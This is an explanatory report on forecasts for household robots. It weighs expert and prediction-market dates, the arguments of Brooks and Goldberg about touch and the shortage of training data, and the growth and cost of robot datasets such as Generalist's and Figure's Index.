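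Partial success could come sooner. The experts in the 2023 study expected robots to take over nearly 40% of the time people spend on domestic chores by 2033. Robots could reach that share by doing a few well-defined jobs while people did the rest. The experts also judged housework easier to automate than looking after children or the elderly, and Metaculus users likewise expected childcare to come much later. In November 2025, their median date for a robot on sale that can safely change a baby's diaper was July 2041, nine years after their date for the general household robot. A baby moves and could be injured if the robot fails, though the movements required are no harder than those for folding a fitted sheet.

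Brooks's forecast for the home is often less relevant than it looks, because it covers how well a robot moves around, not how well it handles objects such as dishes. He predicts that a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, will not be on sale even at a high price before 2030, or at an affordable price before 2035. In July 2026 he thought both dates might be too early, because nobody had shown such a robot even in a lab. A robot on wheels could still be useful in a one-storey flat, even if it couldn't climb the steps in other homes.

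### Human-level dexterity

Once the household events are separated out, forecasters disagree most sharply about hands. Brooks first posted his prediction about humanoid dexterity on social media in March 2025, and repeated it three weeks later in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. His 2026 scorecard adds, though, that dexterity in deployed robots may improve markedly over the decade and still be pathetic beside a person's. He is referring to abilities such as grasping something out of sight, or handling several small objects at once in one hand.

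How much this affects the forecast dates depends on how many chores need such abilities. Holson's experience suggests that fewer do than most roboticists thought. He had chosen tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter because he expected them to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots did them using only cameras, judging force from how the bread and the knife bent. A robot would still need touch to find keys at the bottom of a bag, where cameras can't see them.

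Metaculus users are more optimistic about precise work than current results suggest. In February 2026 no robot had attempted to connect all the cables in a PC, and RoboDojo's best model never plugged in a charger. Yet the median forecast in June was that robots on sale would build a complete PC by August 2030. According to the question, standardised parts make it easier to apply what a robot has learned to a new machine, but the robot must align several components at once to within about a millimetre. Only 19 people had made forecasts, and 16 had for the small house, so a few confident users can shift these estimates by years.

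### Wide ownership

Robots could be capable of most chores long before most households own one. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots have become able to do most manual work. Demand would then be nearly unlimited, but companies would still have to build factories and buy enough components.

Forecasts of humanoid robot sales through 2030 are hard to reconcile. Bank of America expects annual shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a steady growth rate of about 91% a year, that adds up to roughly 2.4 million robots over the five years, for all uses worldwide. A Metaculus forecast from 23 people put sales for domestic tasks alone at 3.47 million by the end of 2030. Bank of America's report cites research projecting that warehouses and factories would account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. The Metaculus forecast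 would require both faster production and a much earlier move into homes.

Brooks cites a much bolder prediction from a humanoid company's chief executive, that 10% of US households will have robots by 2030. With around 130 million households, that means 13 million robots. Starting from 90,000 in 2026, world shipments would have to more than triple every year, even if every robot went to an American home. Brooks describes the 38% annual growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9, sustained over eight years, as very high for a complex technology. Early growth from a small base can be faster than that, so the bank's 91% is possible, but nobody has offered a precedent for tripling year after year.

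In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks gives a general reason to expect delay. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid lab demonstrations. Even software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy. When a reader objected that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology. His rule is hard to apply because the result depends on which year the count starts from. Factory robot arms are decades old, so part of the hardware's slow spread may already be over.

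Robots that work well can also spread slowly. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* described visiting a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch and seemed ready to appear everywhere. Six years later their maker, Starship, was much larger, but the robots were still far from universal. The participant suspected that maintenance and thin profit margins had held them back, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. Home robots will have the same costs, and they will also have the harder job of handling objects.

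More money could make robot ownership widespread sooner. Metaculus users estimate an 80% chance that some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project could build the factories early, but it would be a poor investment if the robots still couldn't do the chores.

### Forecasts that depend on advanced AI

Some people expect household robots soon because they expect very capable AI even sooner. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and AI does most cognitive work by 2028. If AI systems could then run much of robotics research, robots might improve faster than any past trend suggests. This kind of forecast combines a date for the AI with a delay between the AI and the robots, so two people who agree about the delay can still differ by ten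 years about the robots if they differ by ten years about the AI.

Forecasters also have to combine the probabilities. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of such AI by 2028. They see a 60% chance of household robots by 2032 if that happens, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Their overall forecast for 2032 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. Quoting only the 60% leaves out the possibility that the AI comes late.

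The 2030 scenarios in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) provide only weak evidence of what its panellists think about robots. The survey collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. It asked them to weigh up scenarios that combined many abilities. Even in the slowest scenario, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional human guidance. Panellists who expected less from robots had no lower option to choose, and those who chose a faster scenario may have been thinking mainly of office software.

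The panel's eighth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. A forecaster who expects this sooner has reason to expect household robots sooner too, but only to the extent that they think software is what limits the robots.

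### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)* reports that in 2016 a Stanford panel saw signs that the slow growth of home robots would change within fifteen years, and pointed to powerful, cheap chips from phone makers. That period runs until about 2031. Computing power has grown enormously since 2016, but cheap chips have evidently not been enough so far. Rivière and Denain found that companies had deployed robots commercially for navigation, such as food delivery, but not for most household tasks.

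In April 2024 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted a domestic robot within two or three years for about $1,000 a month. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks such claims, listed the result as inconclusive in November 2025, shortly after the company 1X began taking pre-orders for its NEO home robot. The prediction combines a first sale with a robot's ability to do several chores, including dishes and laundry. If customers receive a robot by early 2027 that needs a remote operator for the dishes, only the part about the sale will have come true.

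Self-driving taxis followed a similar pattern. Companies promised cars that would drive themselves, but Brooks says that Waymo's service still relies on people who answer passengers' calls, people who advise stuck cars, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. Home robots may also arrive in a weaker form than promised, and a company could then say it had met its date.

Robot companies themselves have become more cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which one founder after another tried to lower expectations at an industry event. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a hand-held computer that failed because the technology wasn't ready. Such admissions deserve more weight than launch dates, since a company that needs investors has a reason to sound optimistic. A launch date is best read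 as the earliest plausible time for a first sale, and it is almost no evidence of when robots will do chores unsupervised.

Levine also has a company to promote, but he sees unpublished results and makes distinctions that company announcements usually leave out. He hoped for a useful robot within one or two years, and that has happened, at least for towels. This supports his judgement of what is close to working. It is weaker evidence for his five-year median, because going from one chore to a whole household depends on problems that he says researchers haven't yet solved.

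Sceptics have been wrong too. Holson meant his Olympic tasks partly as a prediction, and Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of them much sooner than he expected. That error makes his revised estimate more useful, because he can name the assumption that failed, which was that the robots would need touch sensing. He learned that demonstrations were arriving faster than he thought, but he got no new evidence about turning a demonstration into a product, so he still says at least six years.

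The State of AI report, which had doubted humanoids, concluded that it had been "right about the product and wrong about the capital". Investment in humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025 despite the lack of proven products. The report now tracks whether customers renew their contracts and how often people have to step in. Even if sceptics are right that robots don't work yet, investors may keep paying for data and factories.

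Brooks has the longest public record. In 2018 he predicted that robots giving physical help to the elderly and robots carrying parcels from a van into a house would not be in use before 2028. He marked both predictions correct in July 2026, eighteen months early, which is fair because no one has convincingly demonstrated either kind of robot. But a "not before" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. A long run of successes therefore shows that Brooks is rarely too pessimistic about deployment, but not how long after his dates the events will happen.

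When Brooks did predict that a technology would arrive, he tended to expect it too soon. He thought conversational agents with long-term memory would be in use by 2025, and now says this was too optimistic, though users of current chatbots might disagree. He also admits that he did not foresee language models specifically, or the growth of Falcon 9. His dates are most useful as the earliest to expect products in ordinary homes, and less useful for predicting what a lab will demonstrate next year.

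The forecasting sites have no product to sell, but their estimates can be out of date. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for when a machine would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO had a middle range that began in April 2025, six months earlier. Some users had probably not updated their predictions. Changes in a forecast over time may be more informative than any single figure. Manifold's estimated chance of a reliable household robot before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% that December, even though robots improved during the year. Traders may have learned that a good demonstration was further from a reliable robot than they had assumed, or they may have lowered their estimates only because one of the five years had passed.

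## The case that physical data makes progress slow

One reason to expect the later of these dates is a shortage of data. The best-known version of this argument comes from Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, a Science Robotics editorial, Goldberg (2025) accepts that models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions how soon. He estimates the shortage at about 100,000 years of recordings.

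### How Goldberg reached 100,000 years

Goldberg took the text and images used to train a large vision-language model and converted them into the time a person would need to read or view them. The editorial leaves out the token count and the reading speed, but ordinary values for text alone reproduce the result. The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter, so 20 trillion is a reasonable starting point. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. The calculation is then:

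- 20 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 15.4 trillion words
- 15.4 trillion words ÷ 300 words a minute ≈ 51 billion minutes
- 51 billion minutes ÷ 525,960 minutes a year ≈ 97,500 years

This reader never sleeps. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need almost 300,000 years.

For robots, Goldberg counted only video matched with the robot's motion commands. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of it. He doesn't name the dataset, but the 10,000 hours used to train π0 equal 1.14 years of continuous recording. Dividing 100,000 years by one gives the "100,000x" gap he described in a seminar, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025). Many robots and operators working at once had collected that year of data in slightly less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. This shows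 how far short the 2025 rate of collection fell if robots need as much data as language models. He can't mean it as a forecast, since he also hopes to see such robots in his lifetime.

Goldberg explained in an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that data accumulates slowly because every eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. Ambi Robotics' profile of him, *The Art of Grasping*, reports his view that even with many people working eight-hour days, collecting 100,000 years of data would take a long time. How long depends on the number of operators. The total is about 877 million hours, and a full-time operator works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so 1,000 operators would need about 440 years, while 100,000 would need a little over four.

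### Why he doubts video and simulation

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count, and much of it shows people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. To learn from a video, a robot needs the positions of the fingers and the object in three dimensions, but video is two-dimensional, and software can recover these positions only approximately. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this problem in the foreseeable future.

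His objection applies less to videos that developers now record specifically for robots than to videos that people happened to upload. *HumanScale* (2026) counts about 20,000 hours of public robot recordings, compared with a million hours in a single collection of human video, and argues that the human video can be better for pretraining. Approximate hand positions may be good enough for that first, broad stage of training, even if they are too rough to teach a robot to pick up a wine glass.

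Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips. Goldberg thinks manipulation is harder to simulate because it depends on details that are hard to measure: where the edge of a gripper touches an object, how much each surface gives, and how friction changes with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail after 50 hours of training. Its awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, partly because the simulator got the friction wrong.

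Goldberg's own company complicates this argument, because Ambi trained its sorting robots in simulation. This was possible because the packages are mostly flat and smooth and the robots lift them with suction cups, which avoids much of the difficult contact. The team also made the simulated objects harder to handle than real ones. The robots still can't pick up an unpredictable range of objects. Simulation may therefore be adequate for a job that engineers have simplified, even if it is a poor source of data for robot fingers and crumpled cloth.

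### Brooks's argument from touch

Goldberg's argument is mainly about the quantity of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind, so collecting more of it won't help.

Brooks argues that the successes that inspired these companies, in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, relied on data that engineers had already put into a useful form, so they don't show that a large network can learn almost anything from raw data. Speech software cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. The image networks he discusses copy features of animal vision, and language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words. People had long known how to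 record speech, pictures and writing so that someone elsewhere could understand them, but they have no comparable way to record a touch and play it back.

This history is suggestive but not conclusive. Later vision models do well with much less built-in structure, and some robot datasets, such as RH20T, do record touch. But these recordings are crude compared with what a hand feels. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons add information about stretch and force.

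Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need a better sense of touch than anyone has yet built. But the woman eventually lit the match, and she had learned the task with feeling in her fingers, so a system trained without touch might find a better way to do it without touch. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, though, which a robot with only cameras can't do.

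When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train humanoids on video of people at work. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*, Figure has since expanded this effort with a billion-dollar programme to collect data, including 16 million videos.

When a model learns to imitate people from video alone, its average squared error can't fall below the average variance of the action a given the image o, which measures how much people's actions differ between moments that look identical. For example, someone holding a bottle keeps their fingers still if it is secure, but closes them by three millimetres if they feel it begin to slip. If the two moments look the same on video and are equally common, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 1.5 millimetres, which is wrong in both cases. A model trained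 with flow matching would pick one of the two actions at random, which is no better. Another million hours of video wouldn't lower the minimum error, but recording the slip that the person feels would.

Teleoperation has a different weakness. An operator who can't feel the bottle slip can't demonstrate how to respond, so the skill never enters the data. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of the systems Holson had seen. Operators got no force feedback at the wrist, could do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them, and worked to a precision of about one to three centimetres. This is good enough for folding towels, which may help explain why towels were among the first things robots learned to handle.

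Brooks's argument depends on how much of the missing information a camera can recover. Physical Intelligence succeeded at Holson's Olympic tasks using only cameras, which suggests that cameras can recover more than Brooks allows. RoboDojo's expert operators also completed every task, including plugging in a charger, so those tasks need no more touch than the operators' equipment provided. Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks done out of sight, such as finding something in a bag.

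Another objection from readers of the essay was that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. This is a fair defence of his claim about human-level dexterity, but Stenger's independence also suggests that a robot could do a good deal of housework with little or no touch.

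Another reader recalled that sceptics once thought machines couldn't master language without experiencing the things that words refer to. Brooks admits in the essay that the success of language models surprised him too. That precedent should make anyone cautious about calling a particular sense indispensable. Still, a language model produces the same kind of data it was trained on, while a robot trained on video has to produce forces, which the video doesn't contain.

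Brooks would rather see companies collect different data. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person's gloved hand moves a robot hand mounted about ten centimetres away. Touch sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record contact, while the person feels some resistance at the joints. He also doubts that robots should learn to map each sensor reading directly to an action. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, and he thinks researchers don't yet know how a robot could learn this.

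### Engineering first

Goldberg proposes collecting data from robots that are already doing useful work. Factories have thousands of robots running around the clock, but companies save little of the data, and most of it would be repetitive anyway. General-purpose robots would produce the varied data that training needs, but they don't exist yet. Understanding AI quotes Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calling this a "chicken-and-egg problem".

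Goldberg proposes to get around the shortage of data with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide a job into modules, such as locating an object, planning the arm's path and controlling the motors. They use geometry and physics where these are reliable, and learned models elsewhere. Because engineers can test and replace each module separately, the robot can become reliable enough to sell before there is enough data to train one large model for the whole job. It then records data as it works, which improves its performance and helps it learn a closely related job.

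Ambi's robots began with sorting packages and moved on to stacking them. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, far more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison. Even so, at 5.5 years of data per year, Ambi would take about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data, all of it about packages. In an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg says he expects robotics to advance one application at a time. The weak point in this plan is that some applications have little in common. Stacking packages is similar to sorting them, but clearing a dinner table is very different from both.

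Roboticists argued over the role of engineering at a 2025 conference debate that Goldberg moderated. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus said that no model built from physical first principles can capture tasks such as folding laundry. Russ Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Leslie Kaelbling replied that systems built without such models may work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where people could be hurt. Tedrake's result is good evidence that data can replace some hand-written rules, but it doesn't show how a company should pay for the data.

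The two camps are closer on that question than they sound. The newsletter post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* is by a former supporter of modular methods who now expects data to "solve" robotics. It credits cheaper equipment, noting that a kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single arm some years ago. But it says that data collection by people will always have limits and that robots will eventually have to gather their own. Goldberg would agree, and differs mainly in thinking that engineering is the quickest way to get robots working.

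AI may also make the engineering cheaper. In April 2026, Goldberg and colleagues at several universities and NVIDIA demonstrated robots controlled by programs that an AI agent writes. GPT-6 Astra's best RoboDojo score came from a similar approach. If a model can write the modules, companies may not need a large engineering team for each new job, and Goldberg's application-by-application route could be much faster than it has been at Ambi.

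### Testing the number

Reading time is a poor measure of information. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's point that by the age of four a child has taken in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. At twelve waking hours a day, four years is about 17,500 hours, slightly less than all the public robot recordings that *HumanScale* counted. Yet a four-year-old handles unfamiliar objects better than any robot. Sceptics can reasonably answer that the child also has touch, chooses what to try, and is born with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task, but this means that the number of hours alone doesn't explain the difference.

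Other ways of counting give very different gaps. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares tokens instead of years, and estimates that the open collection from 22 robots has about 1/200,000 as many as a large language dataset. In a remark quoted in *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, by the investment firm Wing, Sergey Levine said the datasets used to train models on several kinds of input, such as text and images, were 10 to 100 times as large as his company's. Starting from π0's 10,000 hours, closing that gap would take at most a million hours, which 500 full-time operators could record in a year. Wing cautions that a second of video showing a gripper slowly approaching a cup contains much less information than 30 tokens of text. Levine's figure may therefore be too low, and Goldberg's may be too high for much the same reason, because neither measures what a robot learns from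 an hour of recording.

Estimates of how long it would take to collect enough robot data depend heavily on how many tokens per camera frame count as useful. The newsletter post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2, and assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second, one per frame. At that rate, one robot recording nonstop would need about 6,300 years. The post raises this to 70,000 years because much of a robot's time produces nothing useful. Each frame contains hundreds of tokens, but the post treats most of them as redundant. If 100 per frame were useful, the estimate would fall to 700 years.

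The post then divides the 70,000 years by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, and arrives at 0.7 years. The last two divisions overstate the gain, because the extra data should be added, not multiplied. Each year of robot data, plus ten of simulation and ten of human video, makes 21 years, not 100, so the same assumptions give a little over three years. This estimate still treats a simulated year as equal to a real one, which Goldberg disputes. The post itself warns that the calculation could fail if the hard part of robotics is contact between the gripper and the world.

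Goldberg's comparison also ignores that robot models such as π0 build on the kind of web data that makes up his 100,000 years. Scientific American compares language models to people who have read every book about sailing but never left dry land. That comparison fits skills that depend on touch, such as handling a rope, better than it fits finding objects. π0.5 has tidied unfamiliar homes, which suggests that robots can generalise to new rooms with far less than 100,000 years of their own data. Its low score on RoboDojo's real robots suggests that they still lack enough data to handle objects precisely.

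Nobody knows how much data general manipulation requires. The 100,000-year figure is how much text developers used for recent language models, not the minimum they needed. GPT-3 could already write fluently after training on 300 billion tokens, or about 1,500 years of reading by the same conversion. Goldberg expects robots to need much more data than language models because physical work is more complex, a possibility also raised in the 2025 survey. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has measured the difference, and a robot that only does housework might need much less.

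Without the number, Goldberg's argument no longer indicates how long it will take for robots to become reliable. It still shows that the web contains almost no robot commands or contact forces, and that someone has to record them in real time. His case for putting robots to work early also still holds, because a robot that earns money can keep collecting data whether the target is a million hours or a billion.

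Brooks's argument doesn't depend on the number, and it poses a harder problem for anyone hoping to speed up progress with money. A company can quickly hire thousands of people to wear cameras, but the video they collect won't record touch. If robots need touch, the company must first develop sensors that are sensitive and durable enough, and work out what they should record.

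## The case that money can buy the data in parallel

The most direct reply to Goldberg is that many people can record at once. His 100,000 years is about 877 million hours of recording, and how long that takes to collect depends on how many people and devices someone will pay for. A million people recording eight hours a day would finish in less than four months if every hour were usable.

The recordings don't depend on one another, so adding people doesn't slow down those already working, as it often does in an engineering project. A hundred thousand people would make a billion recordings a month if each made around ten thousand, or a few hundred a day. Wang Tao, a co-founder of the Chinese company RoboScience, gives that rate per person in Yicai's *机器人为什么还不够聪明* (2026) ("Why robots still aren't smart enough"), but he presents it as an objection to collecting data by hand. His company trains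 its models on internet video and simulation, so he has a reason to make collection by hand look hopeless.

### How fast datasets have grown

Early datasets were small mainly because few people and robots worked on them, and for few hours. In 2018 Google's QT-Opt project had seven robot arms practise grasping for a total of 800 hours over four months. Running around the clock, the same arms could have produced about 20,000 hours. Few other labs could devote seven robots to this work. Karl Pertsch told Davison that the largest datasets in research use around 2023 held a few tens of hours. Open X-Embodiment, the open collection from 22 robots, reached about 2,000 hours within a few months, but it did so by pooling recordings from 21 institutions.

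DROID, a dataset that later became part of Open X-Embodiment, moved recording out of the lab and into places such as students' homes. According to CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a report on robot training centres from a Chinese state research institute, 50 people took twelve months to collect about 350 hours of data, or about seven hours each. Pertsch recalled a colleague who spent much of the project driving robots around in rented vans. A company that hired full-time operators and left the robots in place could collect far more data per person without recording any faster.

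Several companies have since done so, and others have collected data without a robot. In the table, "robot actions" means that the recordings include a robot's own commands or movements.

| Dataset | Date | Hours | Method | Robot actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's QT-Opt | 2018 | 800 | Seven arms practising grasps | Yes |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | About 2,000 | Pooled lab recordings | Yes |
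| DROID | 2024 | About 350 | Teleoperation in many buildings | Yes |
| π0's own data | October 2024 | About 10,000 | Teleoperation | Yes |
| AgiBot World | By March 2025 | Perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 | Teleoperation | Yes |
| Scale AI | Late 2025 | Over 100,000 | Teleoperated and autonomous robots | Yes |
| Generalist | November 2025 | 270,000 | Grippers worn by people | No |
| EgoScale | February 2026 | 20,854 | Egocentric video | No |
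| Generalist | April 2026 | Over 500,000 | Grippers worn by people | No |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 2026 | Over 100,000 | Hand-held grippers | No |
| Memories.ai | November 2026 | Over 1 million in a month | Egocentric video | No |

The AgiBot figure is an estimate. In *Data Hunger*, Xiong counts more than a million recordings covering 217 tasks, and the range is based on an assumed length of 10 to 17 seconds per recording, where 17 seconds is DROID's average. The EgoScale figure comes from NVIDIA, and the Xiaomi figure comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*.

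The largest collections that include robot actions grew from 2,000 hours in 2023 to 100,000 in late 2025, about sevenfold a year. If recordings of people count too, the largest collection grew from 2,000 to 500,000 hours in roughly two and a half years, about ninefold a year. These rates are rough because Scale AI sells recordings to other companies, so its total isn't one training set, and because part of the ninefold growth came from switching to a cheaper kind of recording. Wang puts the largest company's stock of good robot data at about 300,000 hours, which would mean even faster growth, but he may be including Generalist's recordings.

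If the largest collection of robot actions grew sevenfold a year, it would reach 100,000 years of recordings around the middle of 2030. This indicates the size of the task more than the likely date, because each sevenfold increase costs about seven times as much as the last unless recording gets cheaper.

### Generalist's half a million hours

Generalist, an American robotics company, has the best-documented collection of this size. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. To collect it, the company had placed thousands of recording devices around the world, hired several outside firms, and laid its own internet lines to carry the uploads.

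Generalist said then that its collection was accelerating. Five months later it reported "over half a million hours", a total it could have reached at a steady 10,500 hours a week. The true rate may have been higher, since the company gave only a minimum. At 10,500 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,600 years. Since thousands of devices produced 10,000 hours a week, each averaged only a few hours of use a week. Generalist could therefore collect several times as much with the devices it already had, if it could find people to use them for longer.

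Computers can process recordings as fast as they are collected. Generalist's training system can go through 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through 270,000 hours takes about four and a half days, far less time than it took to collect them.

These recordings came from cheap devices that people wore. According to Generalist's 2026 announcement, the base versions of both the company's models used no robot data. The 2025 announcement was less clear, since it credited the company's "robot data operations" and mentioned both devices and robots. The devices are pincers fitted to the wearer's hands, which capture small movements along with video, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The recordings show what a gripper did more directly than video of bare fingers could, but they don't show which commands would make a robot's arm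 do the same. Generalist adds those commands at the end of training, with about one hour of robot data for each task it has reported.

Generalist's half a million hours of recordings don't include robot commands, so they don't reduce the gap that Goldberg measured. But they show that a company can collect 50 times as many hours as π0's developers had if it accepts recordings without those commands.

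### Figure's Index

Figure has gone further. In September 2025 it announced *Project Go-Big*, a plan to film people in buildings owned by Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. By February 2026 Figure intended to spend at least $100 million on data that year, according to TBPN's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). It also tried buying data, but found that no supplier could deliver enough recordings of sufficient variety and quality.

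It then built its own system, Index, which it ran quietly for four months before announcing it in August 2026. Index is a phone app that lets anyone earn money by recording real tasks at home or at work, often with a body camera. Users make beds, stock shelves, change oil and clean out cat litter. Customers can also book a user to come and do their chores, which gives Figure a recording from another home. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads, 44,000 weekly users in 108 countries, 16 million uploaded videos and $15 million in payments. Figure has committed to spending more than $1 billion on data and computing combined over the following twelve months, and says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase.

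Uploads go through five stages:

1. **Filtering.** Software rejects recordings with technical or visual faults, or with unsuitable content.
2. **Fraud review.** Analysts check samples of each user's uploads for attempts to cheat the filters.
3. **Deduplication.** Software converts each segment of video into a list of numbers that represents its content, and discards the segment if the list is too close to that of one already accepted.
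4. **Rebalancing.** Figure sets quotas for tasks, and groups similar recordings so that no type of activity dominates.
5. **Annotation.** Software writes captions that describe each recording at several levels of detail.

The app receives 30 minutes of video every second, which adds up to 43,200 hours, or 4.9 years, of video a day. At this rate, Index would receive as much as Generalist's entire collection in 12 days, and 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. Figure doesn't specify whether the hundredfold increase refers to the daily rate or to the size of the collection. If it refers to the daily rate, Index would receive 100,000 years of video in about 200 days.

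The calculation counts all uploads, but many won't pass the five stages, and Figure hasn't published what share does. At the hundredfold rate, collecting 100,000 years of usable video would take a little over a year if half of the video were usable, and five and a half years if only a tenth were.

That share will probably fall as Index grows, because the software compares each new segment with everything already accepted. The ten-thousandth video of someone loading a dishwasher is more likely to resemble an earlier one than the tenth was. Figure reports 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours. If all 373 tasks were new every thousand hours, Index would add about 16,000 new tasks a day. That rate couldn't last, so most of the later recordings must repeat known tasks in new places, with new objects or in another person's style. Those recordings may still be useful,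 but the total hours will overstate how much Figure has gained.

To reach the hundredfold target, Figure would also have to recruit many more people. The current 43,200 hours a day works out to about an hour for each of the app's 44,000 weekly users. A hundred times as much would require 4.4 million people recording for an hour a day. About one in six people who downloaded the app now uses it in a given week, and at that ratio Figure would need about 26 million downloads. Popular apps easily reach that number, but few of them ask users to film themselves doing an hour of housework.

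The money would be tight too. If Index had received video at its present rate for all four months, it would have about 5.2 million hours, and $15 million in payments would come to $2.90 an hour. Video probably came in more slowly at first, so the true cost is probably higher. Even at $2.90, the whole $1 billion would pay for only about 39,000 years of video, with nothing left for computing. To reach 100,000 years, Figure would have to pay people less or raise more money.

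Index doesn't record robot commands either, so even 100,000 years of its video wouldn't narrow Goldberg's gap. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, credits the programme with a sixfold rise in the robots' success at chores, which is a reason to think the video helps them somewhat. But 200 days is the time needed to match an amount of text with an amount of video, and a general-purpose robot wouldn't necessarily be ready by then.

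### What an hour costs

Prices for the different methods are hard to compare because some cover everything and others only the worker's pay.

| Method | Reported or estimated cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, large operation | About 275 yuan ($40) per usable hour | Equipment, staff and site |
| Teleoperation, small operation | Up to thousands of yuan per hour | Equipment, staff and site |
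| Hand-held gripper or recording glove | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | Equipment only |
| Head camera in a Chinese garment factory | 10 yuan (about $1.50) per recorded hour | Bonus on top of normal wages |
| Figure's Index | At least about $2.90 per uploaded hour (estimate) | Payments to users |

The teleoperation figures, which CAICT takes from the Chinese data firm IT Juzi, show how much a large operation can save by keeping its robots and staff busy. Hand-held devices should cost much less per hour. If a set costs 30,000 yuan and lasts 1,500 hours of recording, it costs 20 yuan an hour on top of the user's wage.

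An uploaded hour of video costs less than a tenth as much as an hour of teleoperation, but the saving is smaller once unusable footage is counted. At $2.90 per uploaded hour, video costs $29 per usable hour if a tenth of it is good enough, and more than $40 if less than about 7% is. Developers also have to reconstruct hand positions, which teleoperation records directly. CAICT points out that the people who record for crowdsourcing projects get little training, and often move awkwardly, misunderstand the task or film the same scene repeatedly. Even someone who folds laundry well has to adapt when recording with a hand-held gripper, handling the cloth in a way that suits the gripper rather than folding as they would at home.

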